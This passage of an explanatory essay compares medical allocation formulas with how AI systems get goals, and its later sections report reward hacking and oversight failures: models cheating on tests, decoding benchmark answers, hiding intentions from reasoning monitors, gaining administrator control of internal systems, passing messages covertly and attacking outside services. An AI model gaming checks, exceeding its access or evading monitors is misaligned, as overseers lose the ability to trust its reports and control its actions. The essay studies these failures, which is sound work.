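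The cases support this reply up to a point. People wrote the heart tiers, New York's colour bands, Stanford's points and Arkansas's care groups without using machine learning to predict anyone's future, yet these rules still led to gaming, poor rankings and decisions that people could not effectively challenge. Wang and colleagues do not claim that hand-written rules are always legitimate, but they recommend returning to simple categories in some cases. Their main example is early COVID-19 vaccine distribution in the US. They praise its categories because the public could understand and debate them, people could plan around them, and officials could reward health workers for taking risks. But the categories sometimes put healthier people ahead of much sicker ones.

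Wang and colleagues also suggest partial lotteries, which pick at random among everyone who meets a minimum standard. These are attractive when predictions are poor, but they can still lead to more deaths, as full lotteries did in the ventilator simulations.

Another reply is that some decisions need only a prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues, whose work Wang and colleagues criticize, compared these decisions to carrying an umbrella, which requires a forecast but no theory of what causes rain. Their medical example was hip and knee replacement for older Americans. Giving the operations of the riskiest 10 per cent of patients to people at lower risk would avert 10,512 operations on patients who were about to die. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 patients who would have lived, nearly four for each futile operation avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much each group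 would gain from surgery, which a prediction of death does not show. Obermeyer was a co-author of the umbrella argument, and the later study of Impact Pro describes health systems reducing their own problem to prediction in the same way.

Narayanan and colleagues also worry that predictive formulas favour utilitarian ethics because years of life are easy to add up. They quote the liver specialist Palak Trivedi, who said that patients found the bias against the young especially unfair because younger people were more often born with liver disease or developed it as children. A prediction of survival cannot take that into account, but a committee can add other considerations to a formula, as OPTN did when it gave lung candidates points for having once donated an organ.

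The two sides agree more about organs than they first appear to. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every available alternative would do serious harm. Narayanan and colleagues accept that doctors cannot choose among thousands of patients by hand in the time available, and see no general case against using an algorithm for livers. The cases favour the critics on the remaining issue, their demand that developers justify their formulas in advance. Residents, patients, legal aid lawyers and academics did much of the work of finding these faults, although the developers could have run some of the same tests in an afternoon.

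### Were the formulas better than what they replaced?

A formula can have a serious fault and still improve on the previous system. Deaths on the waiting list fell, at least at first, after the UK introduced its new liver score and the US introduced its lung score and heart tiers. In each case other changes, such as national sharing of livers or a larger supply of donors, may have helped. MELD replaced a score that doctors could manipulate, but the gap between women and men in access to transplants grew. The performance rule for organ agencies is harder to judge because kidney allocation changed soon afterwards.

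Other formulas have not had a fair comparison. No study in the earlier sections tests Impact Pro against doctors choosing patients without a score, or New York's protocol against doctors' unaided judgement. Arkansas counted the people who lost hours but did not show that the new hours matched people's needs better than the nurses' decisions had. Stanford's formula is most naturally compared with the much simpler rule at the University of California, San Francisco, which reached residents on the first attempt.

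### A decade of public design

The US kidney formula came from a slower, more open process, which Robinson describes in *Voices in the Code*. Narayanan and colleagues credit public participation with uncovering flaws the developers had not expected and with making the final system more legitimate.

One rejected proposal was a score called Life Years from Transplant (LYFT), which favoured the patients a kidney was likely to help for longest. Wang and colleagues give two reasons for its rejection. Its AUC was 0.68, so for about a third of pairs it would have wrongly predicted which patient would live longer. It might also have discouraged people from looking after their kidneys, since someone whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant. The first objection is much stronger, because few people would risk years of dialysis to improve their place on a list.

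The process took ten years, and Narayanan and colleagues point out that a far worse system stayed in use throughout. The process also missed the kidney list's use of race-adjusted estimates, which continued until 2022.

The lung score's history suggests that launching early and correcting later can be an easier way to handle some faults. OPTN launched the score less than five years after deciding on the change, and corrected the blood type points within seven months. Type O patients lost transplants because of that speed. The approach makes sense only if the monitoring can detect the fault and the agency will act on it quickly. The UK liver scheme also had a public consultation, but nothing obliged NHSBT to answer the objection that turned out to matter most.

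### The US rule on discriminatory tools

US law now requires some organizations to look for faults themselves. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule applying the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The rule also requires hospitals, insurers and other covered organizations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them.

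These duties have applied since 1 May 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024). Crowell & Moring, another law firm, notes in its guide *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* that they cover triage flowcharts as well as software.

The National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, argues in *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* that the duty to identify tools should be widened to cover every tool, since a formula can discriminate without using a protected characteristic. The original MELD formula, for example, disadvantaged women but would not have met the rule's description, because its inputs were three blood tests. MELD 3.0, which corrects part of the problem, would meet it because it includes sex. Impact Pro would also qualify, but only because its inputs included age and sex. The general ban on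 discrimination applies whatever the inputs, but without the duty to identify a tool, an organization has less reason to look for a problem.

NHeLP welcomed HHS's refusal to exempt organizations that use a tool as its maker intended. Such an exemption would have let hospitals and developers blame each other. NHeLP also warned that much would depend on what regulators accept as "reasonable efforts", which the rule does not define.

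In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity. HHS's *Notice of Vacatur* (2026) confirms that the rest of the rule, including these duties, remains in force.

In July 2026, HHS announced a separate change that may matter more: it would no longer enforce disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, the law against discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. A practice has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. HHS will still consider statistical gaps, but only as possible evidence of intentional discrimination. LeadingAge, an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, reports that HHS made the change without public consultation. The provisions HHS removed included a ban on criteria that have the effect of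 discriminating by race.

The July change probably weakens the Section 1557 rule for race as well, because that rule requires hospitals to follow the Title VI regulations, although its wording on decision tools has not changed. Nothing suggests that the makers of Impact Pro meant to disadvantage Black patients, so a hospital using a similar score today might face little risk of action by federal regulators on grounds of race. Patients could not easily bring their own challenge, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI. The July change did not alter the separate regulations on sex, age and disability.

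## What carries over to setting goals for capable AI systems

An allocation formula does what its written rules specify, if the software is correct. Developers of modern AI systems mostly cannot write rules for the behaviour they want, so they train a system on signals of good behaviour. Those signals are proxies too, and several have failed in ways that resemble the medical cases. Unlike a formula, an AI system can also find and exploit flaws in its own scoring.

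### How AI systems get their goals

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further towards the behaviour they want, usually with a mixture of methods.

For tasks with answers that a computer can check, such as programming, an automatic grader rewards the model for each success. Reinforcement learning then makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The grader might run a set of tests on a program, using passing the tests as a proxy for a program that works.

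For tasks without such a check, people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's preferences. They then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The main model's target is therefore a prediction of people's opinions about quality.

Those predictions can be poor. *HARVE* (2026) gave eight openly available reward models pairs of answers, one genuine and one that exploited a weakness in this kind of scoring. On average, the models scored the genuine answer higher in 68 to 84 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For one category of exploit, the worst model did so in only 21 per cent.

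Developers can also write principles in ordinary language and have an AI model judge answers against them. Outsiders can read and debate the principles, as they can an organ allocation policy, but the text doesn't show how the judging model will apply them.

A small flaw in any of these signals can have odd results. OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, and the reward model happened to favour answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that models learned to mention these creatures and that OpenAI then trained newer models on some of those answers, which strengthened the habit.

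### Better optimization of an incomplete goal

The care-management score predicted cost accurately, and a version that predicted cost even better would still have underrated Black patients' illness. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result about goals that leave something out. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a machine an objective that includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, so increasing one eventually reduces another.

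Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four amounts cannot add up to more than 100, and no amount can fall below zero. Well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement. The figures below are invented and show one way the four amounts could change.

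| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | What the system maximizes | What the designers value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The incomplete objective works well up to the middle stage, and a trial that stopped there would have been a success. After that, the system's score keeps rising while the results get worse for the designers. The last step is the worst trade-off, raising the score by 1 per cent while the designers lose 12 per cent of what they value.

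According to the theorem, optimizing any incomplete objective will eventually push the person's utility below any given level, whatever algorithm the machine uses. The theorem requires that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one attribute omitted from the objective can fall far enough to cause such a loss. In the table, the loss is limited because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero.

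Medical formulas are similarly limited, since the UK liver score could only reorder patients who were already waiting, whatever it left out. An AI system that acts in the world can keep changing it. Developers do eventually stop training, so the theorem's worst case may never occur. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the training score doesn't show when further training starts to make the real outcome worse.

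Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. One is to forbid the machine from changing anything its objective leaves out, which is hard without a full list of those things. The other is to let people revise the objective regularly or switch the machine off. In the example, the designers should increase revenue and engagement at first, because both are scarce, and stop once all four amounts reach 5.

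Revising the machine's objective is guaranteed to bring an improvement only if the machine does not waste resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people can react, and does not interfere with their ability to change its objective. If it might waste resources without limit, the only safe choice in the model is to switch it off immediately.

### Four ways a measure can fail

A measure can also fail when it includes everything important. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure.

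*Regressional* failure comes from ordinary error. The highest scores are usually too high, partly because of errors in the person's or answer's favor. If true differences and random errors vary by the same amount and both follow a bell curve, patients who score 10 points above average are truly only about 5 points above it, on average. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but it need not change the ranking, since the patient with the highest score is still the best guess for the highest true value.

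El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the damage from optimizing a measure too hard depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. If these gaps are rare enough, optimizing too hard is useless, but it can be harmful if the gaps have a long-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are less rare.

*Extremal* failure happens when a relationship that holds in ordinary conditions breaks down at the extremes. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Allocation formulas are less prone to this because they choose among real patients, most of whom resemble earlier ones. A model in training, however, can produce answers unlike any that people compared to create the preference data. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that these failures are hard to anticipate because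 behaviour can change sharply as a system becomes more powerful.

*Causal* failure happens when someone acts on a measure that was only correlated with the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of longer answers, which may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long. A model that learns to write longer answers will score higher without telling the reader anything more.

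*Adversarial* failure requires someone with different aims, such as a doctor who inserts a balloon pump to raise a patient's priority. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described the models in its experiments as too weak to manipulate the measures used to score them, but warned that this could change. Within three years, models were able to do so.

### Reward hacking in recent tests

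Reward hacking means scoring well on a training or test objective without doing what the objective was meant to capture. In 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for it in tests of hacking skill. In each test, a model had to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system while following rules about how it could look. Every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the computer that ran the test, according to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*.

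A setup error made one of the tests impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's systems. This set off a security alert, and AISI found no damage.

Cheating can be common even in ordinary programming tests. Rogero describes how the software company Cursor audited 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a standard set of problems. An AI auditor judged that in 63 per cent of the successful attempts, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.

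Other tests find much lower rates of cheating. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gives models tools and opportunities for shortcuts. The rate at which models took them ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling these rates, because tests differ in how easily a model can cheat and in what they count as cheating. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted loopholes in 21 games and found that a model's behaviour with one kind of loophole did not predict its behaviour with another.

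Comparing models on the same test gives better evidence about causes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is DeepSeek-V3 with added reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek-V3 cheated only 0.6 per cent of the time on Thaman's benchmark. This suggests that the added training encouraged cheating, though the evidence comes from one family of models.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) tracked small models' true success and reward separately during training. Cheating began when true success stopped improving or started to fall, much as in the second half of the table above. A plausible explanation is that once honest improvement becomes difficult, a shortcut is the easiest way to raise the reward. The models then cheated on other programming problems too.

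### Combining many people's preferences

Training on human preferences also has to combine the views of people who disagree. Vincent Conitzer and co-authors argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should learn from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into a single decision.

A common way to train a reward model gives each answer a score r and assumes that

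P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that 73 per cent of people will prefer A. Each answer gets one score, however divided people are about it. A 73 per cent preference might mean that everyone leans slightly towards A, or that a large group loves it and a small one finds it unacceptable.

This method is also a voting rule, although developers may not think of it as one. Suppose 100 people compare three policies for an AI adviser on organ allocation. Sixty rank urgency first, benefit second and waiting time last. The other 40 rank benefit first, waiting time second and urgency last. If everyone compares every pair, the results are:

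| Comparison | Votes |
|---|---|
| Urgency against benefit | 60 to 40 |
| Urgency against waiting time | 60 to 40 |
| Benefit against waiting time | 100 to 0 |

A majority ranks urgency first, so urgency wins its comparisons with both other options. But when people compare every pair equally often, the formula ranks options by their total number of wins. Benefit has 140 wins, urgency 120 and waiting time 40, so the reward model scores benefit highest. If the developers had never asked about waiting time, urgency would have come first.

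Either result is defensible. Nobody ranks benefit last, but 40 people rank urgency last. An organ committee would have to argue about this in public, as OPTN did over the weights in its lung score. In preference training, the answer can depend on which comparisons the developers happened to collect, and there is no published table of weights that would show it.

### Language models choosing between patients

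Researchers have begun to test how language models would allocate scarce treatment. *Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Duke Institute for Health Innovation has announced work on using such models in organ allocation.

Murray and colleagues gave three models details of real kidneys and patients from OPTN records and asked which pairs were medically suitable. They defined a suitable pair by blood type and by limits on differences in height and weight. The models were right 69 to 78 per cent of the time without being told these criteria, and the best model reached 88 per cent when given them. These models are now old, but a few lines of code applying the three criteria would have scored 100 per cent, so some allocation tasks don't need a language model.

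Moral choices are harder to mark as right or wrong. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues compared how AI models and people chose between two invented kidney patients. Models and people mostly agreed when the patients differed only in age or only in how much they drank. When the younger patient drank more, people tended to choose the younger one, while many models chose the one who drank less. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless of the other facts. The models also rarely chose to flip a coin when offered the option.

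Dickerson and colleagues then trained four small models on 3,960 decisions made by 132 people. Training raised the best model's accuracy in predicting those people's other decisions from 58 to 77 per cent, about the same as a simple decision tree's. After similar training with a coin-flip option, the models did flip coins, but more than 60 per cent of their flips came where the person had made a definite choice.

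Newer models behaved very differently in another experiment. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) described two kidney patients, one of whom had a history of heavy drinking, drug use or smoking that might have contributed to the illness. In an earlier study, 67.6 per cent of people gave the kidney to the other patient. Across 12 models, some run both with and without extended reasoning, the figure was 9.4 per cent with reasoning and 24.7 per cent without. Most models chose at random.

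In a similar scenario, the models rated the patient about as responsible for the behaviour as people did, at 4.43 out of 5 on average against 4.42. But they rated letting the behaviour decide who got the kidney as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of 7 against 3.9. These results probably differ from the earlier coin-flip result because the two patients here were otherwise identical.

Hosseini and colleagues don't assume the human majority is right, because ethicists disagree about penalizing patients for their behaviour. A model trained to match that majority would penalize the behaviour and give the kidney to the other patient, while one trained on a principle of equal treatment might draw lots. The experiment therefore can't show that the models are misaligned until someone decides whose values they should follow.

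It is harder to defend the choices that Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, recorded. They asked a GPT-5 chat model to make 30,618 choices between patients for scarce services, including a place in a complex-care team much like the programmes that used Impact Pro. The instructions said that both patients had the same need, outlook and expected benefit. After correcting for the order of the patients, the researchers estimated these chances of selection for pairs who differed in only one respect:

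| Patient | Compared with | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | White | 80.7% |
| Black | White | 66.3% |
| High-status professional | Hourly or service worker | 30.5% |
| Major donor to the hospital | Non-donor | 32.0% |

These preferences are the opposite of Impact Pro's bias. Someone might defend them as compensation for disadvantage, but no hospital or committee had chosen them. The model also picked the patient listed first in the prompt 76.6 per cent of the time, which has no justification.

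Irrelevant details of the setup also affect models' answers in other ways. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked four models to divide priority between two patients, then asked again after adding a sentence about the patients' backgrounds. In half of the 32 combinations of model and background, the size of the shift depended significantly on whether the model could see its earlier answer. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found that models favoured the patient's autonomy when the patient was deciding, the patient's welfare when a doctor was, and fairness when a committee was. A fixed formula would give the same patients the same scores in all these situations.

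### Where the comparison with formulas breaks down

When people game an allocation formula, the formula stays the same and its designers can study what they did. In reinforcement learning, the system meant to pursue the goal also searches for ways to score well. It may try many more strategies than a transplant centre could, and training strengthens those that score well.

A doctor who expects a random audit may decide that an unnecessary balloon pump is not worth the risk, but in training, a penalty applies only to the cheating that a monitor catches, so it can favour cheating that the monitor misses. Rogero cites research in which models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning kept cheating but learned not to reveal their intentions in that reasoning.

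Anthropic found in 2025 that a model which learned to reward hack also became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Bad behavior did not spread in this way in the medical cases. One remedy, which sounds perverse, is to tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. Cheating is then no longer disobedience, so the model doesn't learn to disobey when it learns to cheat. Rogero reports that this has worked better than other remedies but has gaps, and that researchers don't fully understand why it works.

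An AI system may also behave differently when tested, just as organ agencies may behave better when regulators are watching. An allocation formula calculates the same score whether or not anyone is checking. In the Anthropic experiment, further training on human feedback removed the bad behaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a test made up of conversations would have missed it. Models can also sometimes recognize a test. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had worked out which benchmark it was taking, and in two cases found and decoded the answers.

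A system may learn a goal that nobody specified. Models trained to detect pneumonia from chest X-rays learned to recognize scans from hospitals where the disease was common, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. The label was correct, so checking the target variable would not have revealed the problem. The problem with the UK liver score, by contrast, was visible in its formula, which included survival only up to five years.

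Not all of the differences make AI harder to control. Researchers can run a model thousands of times on invented patients, changing one detail and measuring the effect, as Gandhi and Balas did. Nobody can do that with a hospital committee or a network of transplant centres. A patient group may need years of records to get evidence about a liver formula, while a laboratory can repeat its experiment on a model the same day.

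### Do capable models understand what people mean?

Some people expect AI systems to take goals less literally as they improve. A formula that predicts cost will pick out expensive patients even if the hospital wants to find sick ones. A capable language model, trained on a great deal of text about illness, money and racial inequality, might flag the difference before anyone built the score. On this view, developers can describe what they want in ordinary language and rely on the model to fill the gaps sensibly.

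Some evidence supports this. The two Claude models that never cheated on Thaman's benchmark also completed 86 and 88 per cent of its tasks, so they did not need loopholes to do well. AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more, and thinks a model's training matters as well as its ability. Results from other studies differ on the trend, and one study that Rogero cites found less cheating among more capable models.

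But understanding an instruction does not ensure that a model follows it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models from several developers cheated although they could say that users would not want it. METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, also added different instructions to the same programming task:

| Added instruction | Attempts with reward hacking |
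|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

The differences between the instructions may be due to chance, but no instruction came close to stopping the cheating. These results are from 2025, and the problem has continued in newer models. In 2026, AISI found cases where a model wrote in its reasoning about whether an action would be cheating, then took the action anyway.

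A study by OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to separate what a model believes people want from what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 on made-up facts about both, then set it tasks where the two conflicted. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured what the grader rewards, and increasingly so as its reinforcement learning progressed. This is the most direct evidence against relying only on a model's understanding of what people want, although it concerns one model that is no longer new.

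Some cheating may still come from misunderstanding the rules. When AISI asked models about their attempts, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time and often said the rules allowed it. Clearer rules might help in those cases.

Even if an AI system understood perfectly what people wanted, that would not always settle which goal it should pursue. NHSBT wanted both fewer deaths on the waiting list and more years of life, and these aims can favour different patients. An AI system could explain the conflict to the committee, perhaps better than the original consultation did, but if it chose one aim without telling the committee, it would be making the committee's decision.

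### Checking from outside and reversing course

Outsiders with access to data often exposed the faults in medical formulas, and AI testing depends on similar access. AISI could not fully analyse how GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 reasoned about cheating because it lacked complete access to their written reasoning. Where it did have access, models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning. AISI therefore combines human review with an AI monitor that reads the record of each model's actions, and it treats its counts as minimums because the monitor can miss cases.

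Cheating can also spoil the measurements that outsiders take. METR tried to estimate the longest task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the attempts at cheating. METR did not consider any of the figures reliable. A developer or regulator who wanted to restrict models above a certain level of ability could not have used these figures.

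Monitoring helps only if someone fixes the cause of the problems it reveals. Rogero describes how OpenAI models exploited an internal software system for more than two months in 2026, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI learned of this when the system crashed in early July. The company removed the models' access and repaired the weaknesses they had used, but continued training. Within days the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they attacked the AI company Hugging Face over the internet, apparently to cheat on their tests.

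When OPTN corrected the blood type points in its lung score, the new points took effect on a set date, and the formula did not then disadvantage type O patients in some other way. Repairing one loophole in an AI system leaves in place whatever the model has already learned about looking for loopholes. Developers can go back to an earlier version of the model if they kept one from before the fault began and know when that was. They also have to trace where the faulty model's answers went, because later models may have learned from them, as with the goblins.
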